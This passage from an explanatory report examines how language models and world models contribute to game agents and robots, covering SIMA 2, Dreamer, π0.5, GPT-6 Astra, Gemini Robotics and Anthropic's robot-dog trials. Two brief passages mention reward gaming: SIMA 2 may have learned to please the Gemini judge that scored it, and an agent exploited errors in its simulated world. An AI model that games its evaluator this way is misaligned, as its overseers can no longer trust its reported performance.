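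SIMA 2 kept most of its reasoning ability but lost a noticeable part of it. This is still useful to know, because a model that learned to write thousands of mouse movements might have lost the ability to solve equations. We can't tell from this result what a better mixture of training data would achieve, or whether larger models lose less.

Developers can also avoid the loss by using two models. In one setup, an unmodified Gemini Pro watched the recent video at intervals, kept a written summary of events and sent instructions to SIMA 2, which handled the controls. Together they built a campfire by following a diagram. In another demonstration, a user told them to do the opposite of every instruction from then on, and they did. The team gives no success rates for this arrangement, but it lets an agent limited by its planning benefit from a better chat model without new action training. The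 NetHack experiments support this, since larger language models explored further only when prewritten skills handled the individual moves.

### Practice without human players

Recording people playing games is slow and expensive, so the team tried to have SIMA 2 improve through its own practice. One Gemini model proposed a task that seemed achievable from the current state of the game. SIMA 2 attempted it, and another Gemini model scored the video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 as the pass mark. The team then trained SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeated the process.

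The first trial used a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it passed them all, with a higher average score than people who had hours of experience in the game.

The same kind of judge guided the training and gave the final marks, so the agent may have learned partly to do what that judge scores highly. The marking scheme also penalised unnecessary actions, so a person who wanders a little before picking up the berries loses marks, which may explain some of the agent's lead. The team had adjusted the scheme to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of examples.

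A second trial in ASKA gives better evidence because it used the game's own milestones. This time Gemini chose the tasks and concentrated on skills that the agent was bad at, such as using the unusual crafting menu. Afterwards a person told each agent to advance as far as possible. The self-trained agent, which had learned without seeing any human play in ASKA, built a shelter within an hour. Neither SIMA 1 nor the original SIMA 2 got nearly as far.

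The team then moved the same process to Genie 3, a world model that can supply new places indefinitely. A user gives it a written description or a starting image, and it generates video that responds to the player's key presses and mouse movements, fast enough to play live. Because Genie 3 predicts the video frames directly, nobody has to build the map or write the rules that an ordinary game uses to draw its picture.

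Such a world stores no record that the player has reached the door, so a conventional program cannot check for success and the Gemini judge is needed. The team trained SIMA 2 on tasks in generated cities, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in generated natural landscapes. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the landscape tasks. This carryover from cities to natural landscapes suggests that the agent learned something general about finding its way.

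Nearly all these tasks consisted of walking to something. Generating a world in which an agent can practise handling objects is much harder, because the network has to predict what happens when one thing hits, holds or breaks another. If its predictions are wrong, the agent learns the wrong lessons. Luo and colleagues mention an early experiment in which an agent learned to exploit errors in its simulated world, a strategy that would be useless outside it. The SIMA 2 trial is therefore evidence that agents can learn navigation in generated worlds, but not that robots can learn tasks such as cooking there.

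### Dreamer, an agent without a language model

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn to act using a world model and no language model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) introduced the third version, DreamerV3, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. DreamerV3 was the first agent to learn to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of people playing or a sequence of easier lessons. To find a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground.

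DreamerV3 contains three networks, which learn at the same time while the agent plays:

- **The world model** compresses each picture into a short code and learns to predict the next code and the reward from the agent's action. Unlike LeCun's JEPA, it also learns to redraw the original picture from the code.
- **The actor** chooses actions. It practises on sequences of 16 steps that the world model predicts, so it can try many possibilities without playing them out in the game.
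- **The critic** estimates how much reward will follow after those 16 steps.

Training requires the critic because the important rewards in Minecraft are much more than 16 steps away. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 0.3%, so a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 5% of its full value (0.997^1000), which is enough to influence what the agent does now.

DreamerV3's method of learning is general. With the same settings, it learned more than 150 tasks, from simulated robots to Atari games. But as Luo and colleagues point out, it learned a separate model for each task. An agent that has mastered Minecraft can't use that skill in another game, and it can't follow a request to build a hut instead.

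The next version, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings alone. A robot may break things while learning by trial and error, so it would be useful if an agent could practise entirely in its own predictions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) argues that existing video world models, including Genie 3, still struggle with the exact physics of objects and often need many processors to run. Dreamer 4's world model is more specialised. It predicts what happens in Minecraft when a player breaks a block or uses a crafting table, and it runs in real time on a single graphics processor.

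The researchers first trained the world model to predict video, which required recorded key presses for only a small part of the footage. They then trained it to predict what the player would do in a given task and what reward would follow. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings, and learned to choose actions that led to more reward than the players' actions did.

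Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. Getting diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, a summary from the education site DAIR.AI Academy, Dreamer 4 trained on 2,500 hours of recordings and got an iron pickaxe in 29% of its hour-long games, but a diamond in only 0.7%.

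Dreamer shows that an agent can see, steer and pursue a distant goal in a 3D world without learning anything from text. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that embodied agents will need a descendant of today's chat models, but less against weaker versions. Dreamer 4 selects from tasks it saw in training, while SIMA 2 can respond to a sentence it has never been given before, which a household robot needs to do as well as move.

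### Comparisons that vary the language model

Several recent studies come closer to a clean test of transfer, but none of them varies only the language model.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap compared a language model and a world model as starting points for agents that play Minecraft. One agent, built on Google's openly available vision-language model Gemma 3, learned from recordings of players. Dreamer 4, which was built on a world model, did better. Its practice inside the world model doesn't fully explain this, because the world model also gave better results than Gemma 3 when the agents only imitated the players. In this game, learning to predict video prepared an agent for acting better than learning from text and still images did. However, the world model had learned from video of Minecraft itself, while Gemma 3's training was general. A test in a game that was new to both would be fairer.

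*ZeroHero* (2026) describes an agent that starts with no knowledge of language. All 12.6 million parameters in its small network, including those for vision and language, are initially random. It plays Crafter, a 2D game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, and it writes out its reasoning and notes before each action. After its first stage of training, it reached about nine of the game's 22 achievements per attempt, and it then improved by playing. The demonstrations used to train it came from a pretrained Qwen model, so they passed on knowledge that Qwen had gained from text. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can act without a large language model after training on examples from one, but not that it can learn to act without any knowledge drawn from internet text.

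*LA4VLA* (2026) compared versions of a robot model with and without an extra round of training on written instructions paired with movements, but no images. The versions with this training succeeded more often. Because the text described robot movements, the result supports training on words and actions together but provides little evidence about what a model gains from novels or computer code.

Liu and colleagues make two comparisons that bear on the question, although they designed neither to answer it. The first is between older and newer Minecraft agents. VPT, an OpenAI network that learned mostly by watching videos of people playing, was trained on about 70,000 hours of gameplay and succeeded in 3.5% of the OpenHA tasks. JARVIS-VLA, which started from a vision-language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 192 hours and succeeded in 24.5%. Starting from a pretrained model seems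 to greatly reduce the gameplay data needed. But OpenHA tests whether an agent follows instructions, which a network trained on unlabelled videos has had little chance to learn. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of JARVIS-VLA's advantage comes from understanding the request and how much from being better able to carry it out.

The second comparison is between three sizes of another game-playing agent, GameScaling, each trained on 1,600 hours of human play. In OmniGameArena, the 0.8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.168, the 2-billion version 0.135 and the 9-billion version 0.361. If larger versions start with better language skills, these scores roughly fit the idea that such skills transfer to games, except that the middle version did worst. But a larger network might also learn more from the gameplay itself. The scores are also very uncertain because each version had only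 five attempts per game. In the shooting game, the plausible range for the largest version runs from 0.30 to 1.

Experiments with Script2Play show the limits of transfer more clearly. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Minecraft alone, it succeeded in 45.9% of the OpenHA tasks but averaged only 0.028 in OmniGameArena. What it had learned from text and images did not help it carry its skills over to other games. The main version, which had also practised in 41 Roblox games, did carry them over.

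They then trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on different selections of those games. Copies trained on shooting scored between 0.72 and 0.99 in OmniGameArena's shooting game, while those trained only on jumping, dodging or both scored zero. The base model's training data must have included plenty of writing about shooting games, but that was not enough for it to hit anything. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.71 in the same game with the clock stopped, and its maker has not disclosed any gameplay training. Either a much larger model can learn from text and images what a small one has to learn from gameplay, or Gemini was trained on gameplay too.

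## Language models in robots: laboratory comparisons and factory pilots

Robots also raise the question of what a model can learn from text and images and what it must learn from practice. Conditions are harder than in games because recordings of robots at work are scarce, as Goldberg's data gap illustrates, and the real world cannot be paused. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 suggest that training on web data mostly helps a robot recognise objects and choose its next step, while most of its skill at moving comes from recordings of robots. In tests in October 2026, however, GPT-6 Astra moved objects with real robot arms without seeing a demonstration, which complicates this division.

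### From camera images to motor commands

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a vision-language model with action training that lets it output movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence that tidies kitchens and bedrooms. Suppose someone asks its two-armed, wheeled robot to put the dishes in the sink. The system repeats these steps:

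1. The model receives pictures from the robot's cameras, the request and the current positions of the joints, all converted into tokens.
2. It writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller network attached to it, called the action expert, produces a short series of target positions for the arms, grippers and body, and target speeds for the wheels.
4. Simple controllers drive the motors toward these targets, which change 50 times a second.

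No software other than the model plans a path or checks for collisions. The model produces new movements more often than it chooses a new step in words.

Black and colleagues write the division between words and movement as a product of two probabilities:

P(movement, step | scene, request) = P(movement | scene, step) × P(step | scene, request)

The request affects the movement only through the step the model writes. If the model wrongly writes "pick up the cup", even a perfect action expert will pick up the cup.

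The action expert produces movements with a method called flow matching, because writing them one token at a time would be too slow. During training, software mixes each recorded movement with random noise as τ × movement + (1 − τ) × noise, where τ lies between 0 and 1. The network learns which direction leads from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise and reaches a usable movement in ten small corrections. The action expert's weights are random when training begins, so anything it gains from web data has to come through the larger model it is attached to.

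Most of the robot data was recorded while people steered robots by remote control. Only about 400 hours came from wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot, written descriptions of steps, and captioned pictures from the web.

### Why many robots use a slow model and a fast one

Chat models are far too slow to supply 50 targets a second, so many developers let a slower model decide what to do and a faster one decide how to move. Google DeepMind sells the two as separate models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), by the company's head of robotics, describes Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model that talks to people, plans and tracks progress, and Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA that moves the robot. According to *Introducing Gemini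 Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), ER 2 can work out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

Humanoid robots usually need a third layer because they can fall over. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a humanoid running a smaller Google VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device. The VLA processes images from two head cameras, outputs 1.6 seconds of movement, and processes new images once the robot has finished that movement. It sets joint angles for the arms and hands but only a walking speed and direction for the legs. A separate controller, trained through trial and error, keeps the robot balanced and moves the individual joints. If someone moves a cup during those 1.6 seconds, the balance controller will not detect the change, and the VLA will respond only in its next round.

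Splitting the work also lets researchers test the planner separately. Google had ER 2 direct a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person operating a robot by remote control. ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, with all three. The human operator removes most of the difficulty of moving, so the improvement in that test must come mainly from better decisions.

### What web data adds

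Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early vision-language-action model (VLA). It output robot movements as tokens, much as a chatbot writes words. Black and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training a VLA on web images and text as well as robot recordings helped it handle new objects and backgrounds. To examine this more closely, they trained versions of the VLA π0.5 that each lacked one kind of data. They tested the robots in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data.

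| Data left out | Household tasks | Picking up the object a person names | Choosing the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pictures and text | No significant change | Significantly worse with unfamiliar kinds of object | Significantly worse |
| Recordings of other robots | Significantly worse | Significantly worse with familiar and unfamiliar kinds | Not tested |

Web pictures can teach a robot what an unusual utensil looks like, which helps the robot find it, but lifting a plate depends on training examples of robots lifting things. The household result is less certain than it looks, because the team ran each task only ten times per version and could have missed a modest loss in performance, and because those tasks also require choosing steps.

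Every version of π0.5 in the experiment, including the one without web data, started from a vision-language model that had already been trained on data from the web. The comparison therefore measures the value of continuing to train on web data, but it can't show how a robot would perform without a language model. Testing that would require giving the same robot training to a network that starts with random weights, a comparison the SIMA 2 tests also lacked.

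The team also tried different planners with the same movement system. OpenAI's GPT-4, which received a description of the task and a list of common steps to choose from, did worst. Sending the request straight to the movement system, with no planner, worked better. GPT-4 surely had more general knowledge of kitchens than π0.5, but it had no training on what this robot saw and could do. π0.5 even did better with its own choice of steps than with a human expert's, perhaps because it had learned which steps its movement system could carry out. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about today's chat models. It does show that general knowledge can fail to help a robot when the planner wasn't trained on what the robot can do.

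Variety in the robot data also helped. As Black and colleagues raised the number of training locations from three to 104, while keeping the amount of data the same, performance in new rooms generally rose. The version trained in all 104 did about as well as one trained in the test rooms. Versions trained on the housework recordings without the mixture of other data did much worse, even when the recordings came from the test rooms. This is good evidence for transfer, though the mixture contains data from other robots as well as language, and the table suggests that the data from other robots matter more for movement. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer motions learned on one robot to another.

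### Choosing the right object and grasping it

*VQActFlow* (2026) counted mistakes of understanding separately from mistakes of movement. A humanoid robot had to put a red ball, a cup, a bottle or a medicine bottle into the same bin, depending on the instruction. The researchers recorded 140 demonstrations for each object, then ran 80 trials with an ordinary setting and 80 with one that strengthened the instruction's influence on the movement.

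| Outcome | Ordinary setting | Stronger influence of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 19 | 46 |
| Wrong object | 33 | 2 |
| Right object, but missed the grasp | 28 | 32 |

Nearly all the errors that disappeared were mistakes about which object to take. The researchers conclude that the setting did not change the rate of missed grasps, but their own figures are a little more favourable. In the second condition the robot almost always went for the right object, doing so 78 times compared with 47 in the first, and the share of those attempts that failed fell from 60% to 41%. A clearer goal may also help the robot grasp objects, or the bottle, which gained the most, may simply be easier to grasp than the others.

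Changing an object's position also tests a robot's movement without changing the request. In *EATR-Stereo* (2026), a humanoid had to walk to a bottle and handle it. The robot completed 90% of the stages when the bottle was in the same place as in the demonstrations and 70% when the bottle was somewhere new. The instruction was equally clear in both cases, so language can't explain the difference. The researchers' method, which makes better use of a pair of cameras, completed the whole task in 12 of 20 trials. The standard version of Nvidia's GR00T, the VLA they compared it with, completed seven.

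*Z-sight* (2026) reports similar trouble on simulated humanoids. VLAs that predicted only actions did much worse when the targets appeared in random positions. A model that also predicted how the scene would change did better. In one task, carrying an object between tables, it succeeded 84.4% of the time, compared with 38.9% for a competing model. World-model researchers such as LeCun would expect this, although the *Z-sight* model adds prediction to a VLA rather than replacing the VLA. Both teams tested their own systems, so independent researchers still need to confirm the size of the advantage.

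### A chat model at the controls

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026) tested whether a chat model without robot demonstrations could control eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid. If language models contributed only understanding, such a model should be nearly helpless at moving an arm. Astra received camera images and had to specify the movements itself, without ready-made skills such as "pick" or "insert". A person supplied notes on each robot's joint limits and camera positions, and in some cases on where to grip an object.

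| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth on one of the robot arms | 2 of 4 |
| Moving through rooms and searching | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

With so few trials, the true success rate could be from about 73% to almost 100% for rigid objects, and as high as 25% for plugs. Still, a model that no one had trained for these robots was reliable at a task that occupied roboticists for decades. A year earlier, the chat models in Butter-Bench had struggled even though other software drove the robot.

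One of Astra's successes is hard to explain as imitation. It had to put a flower in a vase, but the vase's opening was out of view of the camera on the arm holding the flower. Astra moved its other arm until that arm's camera had the opening in view, then inserted the flower. People who steer robots by remote control usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so their recordings contain few such movements. Astra probably worked out from general knowledge that it needed a better view. If so, that knowledge helped it act as well as understand the request. But this is only one example, and outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on robot tasks.

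Astra was far too slow for ordinary work. On the humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run thinking, and one manipulation attempt took over an hour. If the thinking were instant, an hour-long run would still take about six minutes. Long runs also wear out the machine. Both attempts at collecting flowers ended when a robot's torso overheated, and the finger joints of a mechanical hand stalled under load because Astra could not directly measure how hard it was pushing.

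In simulation, which can pause while a model computes, the team could compare Astra with π0.5 and combine the two. The team used RoboDojo, a set of mostly two-armed tasks for which π0.5 had received extra training. "Demonstrations" in this table means that Astra could study successful recordings beforehand and keep notes, example movements and small programs, but its weights did not change.

| Who controls the robot in RoboDojo | Success | Astra's tokens (millions) |
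|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra names the steps, π0.5 moves | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| π0.5 proposes movements, Astra checks them four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra with demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra with demonstrations, also checking π0.5's proposals | 54.2% | 19.3 |

A much better planner did not improve π0.5's results at all when the planner only named the steps. In NetHack, ready-made skills let better language models get further because those skills worked. A planner can't make up for a movement system that fails at most steps unless it also checks and corrects the movements. The last two rows show the value of action training. π0.5 succeeded only 7% of the time by itself, but its proposals raised Astra's success rate from 29.7% to 54.2%, so π0.5 supplied something that a strong chat model still lacked even with access to the same kind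 of demonstrations.

Astra's success rate also depended on the form of its commands. It succeeded in 15.6% of tasks when it specified where the robot's hand should go and other software worked out the joint angles, but in only 9.7% when it had to set the joint angles itself. Part of the reason may be that people have written much more about moving a hand to the left than about setting an elbow motor to 43 degrees.

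With demonstrations and up to ten times the normal number of steps, Astra reached 81.9% in RoboDojo. This shows how much a system can recover from its own mistakes when given extra steps, but real robots can rarely take that many. Extra steps also can't undo a permanent error. In one simulated task, the cup tipped over and the liquid spilled. Astra set the cup upright and went on pouring, but it could no longer succeed.

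Astra also had trouble detecting whether it had succeeded. It once classified a mug as hanging on a peg because the handle and the peg overlapped in the camera image, and the mug ended up on the table. Google's ER 2 has a related weakness. Hansen and Xu had it sort moments of a video into five levels of progress, from just begun to nearly complete, and it was right 57.4% of the time. It was much better at finding when a particular event occurred, such as the moment to stop pouring, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second.

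### Google's newest robots

In July 2026, Google DeepMind extended its VLA from controlling a humanoid's upper body to controlling its whole body. The new model, Gemini Robotics 2, enabled Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 to walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. Parada writes that the on-device version can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, and acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster. *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the model can complete tasks it was not trained on. If so, the model must already contain much of what it needs for a new robot or task, though it could have learned this from other robots' recordings as well as from language.

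Google announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and handling liquid with a pipette. Its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the task, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so a task whose success rate doubled may have gone from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, and only the second would be useful to a customer.

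Google also tested the system in two working Mercedes-Benz factories, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, a job called kitting. A reasoning model followed the workflow while the VLA controlled the arms and hands. Google reported a success rate of 96%.

Infobae doesn't specify what counted as one success, which greatly affects what the figure means.

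| If one success is | Chance that a 30-part tray has no errors | Errors per part |
|---|---|---|
| One bracket in the right place | 0.96^30, or about 29% | 1 in 25 |
| One complete tray | 96% | About 1 in 735 |

The first row assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Infobae reports that the robot fixed gaps by itself, so more than 29% of the finished trays may have been faultless, depending on whether the 96% already includes those repairs. Errors may also cluster, for instance when brackets tangle in a bin, which would leave more of the other trays faultless. The tests of π0.5 gave partial credit, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink received about 50%.

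A factory operator would also want to know how many trays the robot filled per hour and how often a person had to step in. Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said closing the last 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. In the same report, Parada said developers have to choose between a robot that is as accurate as possible in particular situations and one that can do many things.

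Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the models in the pilot improved greatly over a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved into the factory. So a VLA can become fairly reliable at a real job, in a place where lighting and parts vary more than in a laboratory. But the extra training was for a single job, and we can't infer from the result how well the robot would do other tasks, such as sweeping up dropped brackets. Kitting also makes little use of what models seem to learn from web data, because the objects are familiar and the instructions hardly change. The pilot is therefore better evidence that working robots will contain language models than that skill with text makes robots better at moving.

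### Independent tests and roboticists' objections

The same robot model can get very different scores in outside tests. *TAO-DA* (2026) reports that π0.5 averaged 80.5% on tasks that need one arm, after the researchers trained it further on their own recordings from a humanoid. The Joint Research Team also gave π0.5 extra training for its RoboDojo test, but the model scored 6.9%. The TAO-DA researchers were promoting a rival model, which scored 88.4%, so they had no reason to inflate π0.5's score. Most of the difference must come from the tasks. A company's success rate is hard to interpret until competitors' robots have attempted the same tasks under the same rules.

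The Joint Research Team also ran Astra on BEHAVIOR, an established simulation of long household activities. Even with demonstrations to study, Astra had some of its lowest success rates there and on a test of long-distance navigation. It made progress and then lost it, as when a jar tilted in the robot's grip and fell to the floor.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that weak generalisation was the biggest bottleneck for embodied AI, according to an article on world models in the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报, *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). Wang sells humanoids, so he has little to gain from admitting that they do badly in unfamiliar situations, although his company is also developing models meant to solve the problem. The drop from 90% to 70% when a bottle stood in a new place is a small example of weak generalisation.

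Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argues that humanoids won't become dexterous by learning from videos of people, because human hands depend on a rich sense of touch that video doesn't record. Text doesn't record touch either, so his objection applies to chat models as much as to LeCun's video-based networks. Astra failed to insert a plug in 11 attempts and did not detect that the fingers had stalled, which is consistent with his argument.

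Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* now claims "human-level dexterity", which is more than Brooks would expect, although in July Parada still described such dexterity as a goal. Tying a bow is impressive, but it is a small part of what a human hand can do. Infobae also reports that the training drew on a sense of touch shared among several robots and built from 5,000 hours of recorded handling. If touch data turns out to be what the robots were missing, Brooks will have been right about the problem but may have overestimated how hard it is to solve.

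The Joint Research Team has built a prototype of a harder test, in which tasks come from people's everyday needs, the agent gets no demonstrations, and time keeps passing while it thinks. Astra left a refrigerator open, struggled with unfamiliar mechanisms and acted on outdated views of its surroundings. Running Gemini Robotics 2.5 on this test, without weeks of preparation, would be more informative about general agents than a rise from 96% to 99% in the factory.

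## Language models as tools for building robots and agents

A chat model may help people build a robot that does physical tasks the model can't do itself, such as inserting a plug. Engineers do much of this work at a keyboard. They write the software that connects the robot's sensors and motors, decide what to reward in training, build simulations for the robot to practice in and study recordings of failures. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has tested on a very small scale how much a language model speeds up such work.

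### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight employees with little experience of robots into two teams and gave each team a four-legged robot (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). Only one team could use Claude. Each team had to get its robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a control program they wrote themselves, and finally with a program that let the robot find and fetch the ball on its own.

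The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. By the end of the day, its robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but could not bring it back.

Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and some of the information online was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunchtime, so the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once that team had a video feed, it wrote its control program faster than the team with Claude, but its program showed the operator only occasional still pictures, while the other team's streamed live video.

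The result is weak evidence about how much Claude helps. With only two teams, the one using Claude would have finished first half the time even if Claude made no difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed the second team more than it would slow people who had never relied on it. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. The trouble with the connection is stronger evidence than the overall times, because observers could see why one team lost hours and the other didn't.

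Ten months later, Anthropic researchers repeated most of the software tasks without the teams (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026, *Project Fetch*). Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Claude Opus 4.1, the model available to the team in 2025, had failed at these tasks alone because it couldn't connect to the robot.

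| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same four and one more | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 also failed to write a program that fetched the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball toward the starting point, but it controlled the ball poorly. With some practice, people steering the robot by hand had learned to notice when the ball rolled off course and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that succeeded, so the robot was capable of fetching autonomously. None of the tasks required the model to develop the low-level control that moves a robot's legs.

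Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general scaling, not to any concerted effort to make Claude better at robotics. If so, general progress in language models carries over to robotics, at least when the work consists of reading documentation and writing code.

### Letting a model write the rewards

An agent that learns by reinforcement needs a formula that turns its behaviour into a reward, and such formulas are hard to write. A robot that gets a reward for keeping its hand near a door handle may hold its hand there and never open the door. Engineers usually try a formula, watch what the robot learns and adjust the formula until it works.

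*Eureka* (2023) used GPT-4 to write candidate rewards as computer code, then trained simulated robots with them. GPT-4 received a summary of how the training had gone and revised its rewards. Its rewards worked at least as well as those written by people on 15 of 20 tasks that required dexterity, and on every task in a second group of simulated robot tasks.

Most of the rewards that beat the human ones had little in common with them, so GPT-4 was probably not just repeating formulas it had seen in training. Replacing it with the weaker GPT-3.5 made the results worse, but they still matched or beat the human rewards on most tasks in the second group. The better language model helped, but much of the success came from trying many rewards and keeping the ones that worked. This method depends on trials that are easy to repeat. A simulated hand can drop a ball thousands of times without anyone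 having to pick it up, as they would with a real hand.

### Practice worlds made from camera footage

Robots could already practice quickly in simulation before chat models started to build the scenes. Seoul Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper, reported in October 2026 that Nvidia had generated more than 750,000 movements in 11 hours, which would take people about 6,500 hours to produce by steering robots. It also reported that at the University of California, Berkeley, thousands of simulated humanoids trained at once and learned to walk in about 15 minutes. But somebody has to build each simulated scene, with objects of the right size and weight and hinges that turn the right way, and a robot meant for many homes needs many scenes.

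Google now uses its chat model Gemini 4 Argon as a tool for building robots. Rao (2026) explains in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* that Argon can build a simulation from a robot's camera images, first-person video or a paper sketch. In one example, a four-legged robot with an arm had to throw soda cans into a bin that had a foot pedal. Argon built a copy of the bin, including its moving parts, in the physics simulator MuJoCo and practised the task there.

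In another test, which Seoul Shinmun describes, Google's researchers showed Argon a video of a person playing cornhole, a game of throwing beanbags at a target. The robot learned to throw in these steps:

1. Argon tracked the swing of the person's arm and converted it into movements of a humanoid's joints and hand.
2. It used a camera to measure where the target was in three dimensions.
3. It practised the throw in simulation.
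4. It studied video of the throws to work out what had gone wrong, and reduced the error.

The last step automates part of an engineer's job, but it is only as reliable as the model's interpretation of the video. Astra once mistook a mug in front of a peg for a mug hanging on it, and an engineer who relied on that diagnosis would have looked for the fault in the wrong place. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) uses vision-language models to help turn real videos into simulated tests and to score the robots, but it guards against such mistakes by also asking people which robot did better.

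Google used Argon in the same way for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model in the Mercedes-Benz factories. Infobae reports that Argon generated thousands of simulated trials from scenes filmed with real cameras, and that the robot learned from both these trials and real demonstrations. Argon also helped researchers find out from video why a task had failed. UA.News reports that the simulations helped the system adapt more quickly to new tasks and conditions.

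The simulated trials should reduce the number of demonstrations people must record, but neither report says by how many. The closest figure comes from Infobae, which says robots can learn more than 200 new tasks in weeks instead of months. That speedup could also come from the model itself, the 5,000 hours of touch data or better demonstrations. To isolate Argon's contribution, Google would have to train the same robot model with and without the simulated trials and compare how many real demonstrations each version needed to reach the same success rate.

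### If AI automates its own research

Some people expect language models to do much more than speed up programming. Their argument starts from a pattern Anthropic describes, in which models first help people with a task and later do it alone, as Claude did with most of the robot dog's software. If models can eventually do AI research alone, thousands of copies could work on robot learning day and night, testing new training methods in simulation.

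One good method might matter more than any amount of extra data. A child learns to handle a cup with far less than the 100,000 years of data in Goldberg's estimate, so a much more efficient way of learning must exist. If automated researchers found one, robots could improve suddenly, even after years of slow progress. Anthropic says that developers whose models come close to automating AI research should watch robotics for "abrupt improvement", though it does not predict that this will happen.

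Anthropic also mentions two reasons for doubt. Nobody knows how much testing in the physical world would slow progress, and controlling an existing robot is easier than designing and building a better one. Both objections apply even if forecasts of automated programmers are right.

### Why the slowest stage matters

Suppose software takes up 40% of the time in a robotics project, while building hardware, collecting data and testing take up the other 60%. If language models make the software work ten times faster, the project takes

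0.60 + 0.40/10 = 0.64,

or 64% as long as before. A tenfold gain in one stage makes the whole project only about 1.6 times faster.

| Change | Software | Physical work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Software 10 times faster | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| Software 100 times faster | 0.4 | 60 | 60.4 |
| Software 10 times faster, physical work halved | 4 | 30 | 34 |

Once writing the software takes little time, speeding it up further hardly helps. Halving the physical work then saves far more time, so simulations that replace real trials could be more valuable than faster coding. The proportions are invented, and real ones vary by project. The robot dog tasks that Opus 4.7 finished quickly were almost entirely software, on a finished robot that Anthropic had bought, so they provide little evidence about projects that must build their own robots.

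The calculation also assumes that the stages happen one after another. If a team writes its software while it waits eight months for a new robot hand, finishing the software early may save no time. But a team that writes software faster can try more ideas on each robot, which may lead to a better robot rather than an earlier one.

Better programming doesn't remove the need for physical work such as testing. To tell reliably whether a change has raised a robot's success rate from 80% to 85%, engineers need about 900 attempts with each version. At two minutes per attempt, that is 30 hours per version. Ten robots can do it in three hours, but somebody has to build and repair them. Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* calls the slow cycle of developing models a bottleneck as important as the shortage of data. Genesis AI develops simulation software, so it has an interest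 in this claim, but the arithmetic supports it. Automated researchers would make the problem worse at first, since they would produce new versions faster than anyone could test them on real machines.

### What simulations leave out

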